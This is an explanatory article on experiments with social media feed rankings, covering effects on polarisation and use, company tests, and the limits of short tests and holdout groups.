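The paper's subtitle claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is only partly right. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers. People who disliked the new feed could have switched to their phones, where the ranking was unchanged, and this would have counted as less use. The effect on polarisation might also be larger if the new ranking applied on phones.

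The polarisation result may also be due to chance. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and if the rankings had no effect on any of them, ten independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. However, the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Stray and colleagues' summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect because they tested different algorithms. This is plausible, since a chronological order does not specifically target hostile posts.

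| Experiment | Participants and length | Who changed the feed | Effect on polarisation | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 per platform, three months | Meta | None detected | Down 20% on Facebook, 10% on Instagram |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965, seven weeks | Users, with X's own setting | None detected | Up when people turned the algorithm on |
| Milli and colleagues | 806, one set of tweets at a time | Nobody; the researchers simulated the feed | Not tested over time | Not tested |
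| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256, ten days | Researchers, with an extension | About 2 degrees either way | None, or slightly down |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, six months | Researchers, with an extension | 1.5 points down | Down on two platforms, up on one |

All five studies recruited Americans, and none covered TikTok or YouTube, where the disputed recommendations are often about dieting, sadness or gambling rather than politics. A platform could calm political arguments and still keep teenagers up late. Detecting this would require measuring other outcomes, such as sleep, regret about time spent, or whether people managed to avoid a topic they wanted to give up.

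The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Smitha Milli and Jonathan Stray, for example, both worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and on Cunningham and colleagues' report about the platforms' own tests.

### What companies have found in their own tests

Companies can run much larger experiments than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues collected many of the company results that have become public through announcements, leaks and court cases. Ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A test needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, so small studies will usually miss it.

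In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a ranking meant to favour "meaningful social interactions". Their general wellbeing was no different from that of a group that had gone six months without the change. When Instagram hid the number of likes, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but wellbeing did not change. One platform told the workshop behind the report that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce the unwanted messages teenagers get from strangers, but making teenagers happier in general is much harder.

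A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on the people most at risk. An average change of 1% across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest.

Tests of explicit feedback had more encouraging results on narrower measures. In 2022, Facebook gave a model that predicts what people will dislike new signals, such as whether they clicked the "X" to close a post. When it used the model in ranking, ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%. These results support acting on what people say they want, at least when they are judging individual posts.

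However, the company chooses the question. Workshop participants often got different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed the company adopted the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way may help find bad posts, but it is no longer an independent check on whether users agree with the company about which posts are bad.

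### How a two-week test can mislead

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Some also keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get the new features, and compare it with everyone else over six to 12 months. The two methods can give different results. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos and Facebook's removal of quality terms both had early effects on use that later reversed. When YouTube began to favour watch time in 2012, clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the service in the long run.

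A short test mostly measures what people do while they still use the service. Suppose 1,000 people each view 100 posts a day, and 2% of those remaining quit every month. A company tries a ranking with more clickbait, which raises viewing to 102 posts per person a day but raises the monthly quitting rate to 2.3%.

| Time since the change | Users left, old ranking | Users left, new ranking | Total posts viewed a day, old | Total posts viewed a day, new | Difference |
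|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 990 | 988 | 99,000 | 100,800 | +1.8% |
| Six months | 886 | 870 | 88,600 | 88,700 | +0.1% |
| One year | 785 | 756 | 78,500 | 77,100 | −1.7% |

After two weeks, the clickbait ranking looks like a success because everyone immediately views more posts. But the loss grows as people leave, so the old ranking does better after about six and a half months, and the gap then keeps widening.

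The company would have trouble spotting the problem early. To have an 80% chance of detecting the extra departures, it would need about 70,000 people in each group if the experiment ran for two weeks, but only about 3,500 if it ran for a year. Two weeks is also too short to know who has quit, since someone who hasn't opened the app for ten days may just be on holiday.

Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to respond fully to a ranking change. In a 2018 Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The much larger fall in 2020 came from a different experiment, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a slow response.

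### Long-running comparison groups

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends requiring platforms to continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent third party audit them. The institute's summary for policymakers outside the United States adds that platforms should measure and disclose the harm their recommender systems do to at-risk groups. This would address harm to a minority that averages conceal.

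A holdout group does not get the new features. This is harmless if the feature is a different mix of cooking videos, but not if it is a safeguard, like the one withheld from TikTok's control group. A legal duty to run holdouts would therefore need an exception for safeguards or a rule for ending a test early once the benefit is clear.

Even a year-long holdout misses some effects. If a new ranking promotes content that provokes outrage, creators will make more of it, and some of it will reach the holdout group too. The comparison would then understate the harm, because both groups would be worse off than before the change.

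The result also depends on what the company measures. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years probably get some value from it. But people also return out of habit, or because all their friends are there, so a holdout that measures only whether users return can't replace asking them about their experience.

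Those surveys have to include people who have left the service. Suppose 900 users rate a service 4 out of 5 and another 100 rate it 1, for an average of 3.7. If a new ranking drives away the unhappy 100, the average among the remaining users rises to 4.0, although nobody likes the service any better. A company can avoid this mistake by inviting everyone in the original groups to answer.
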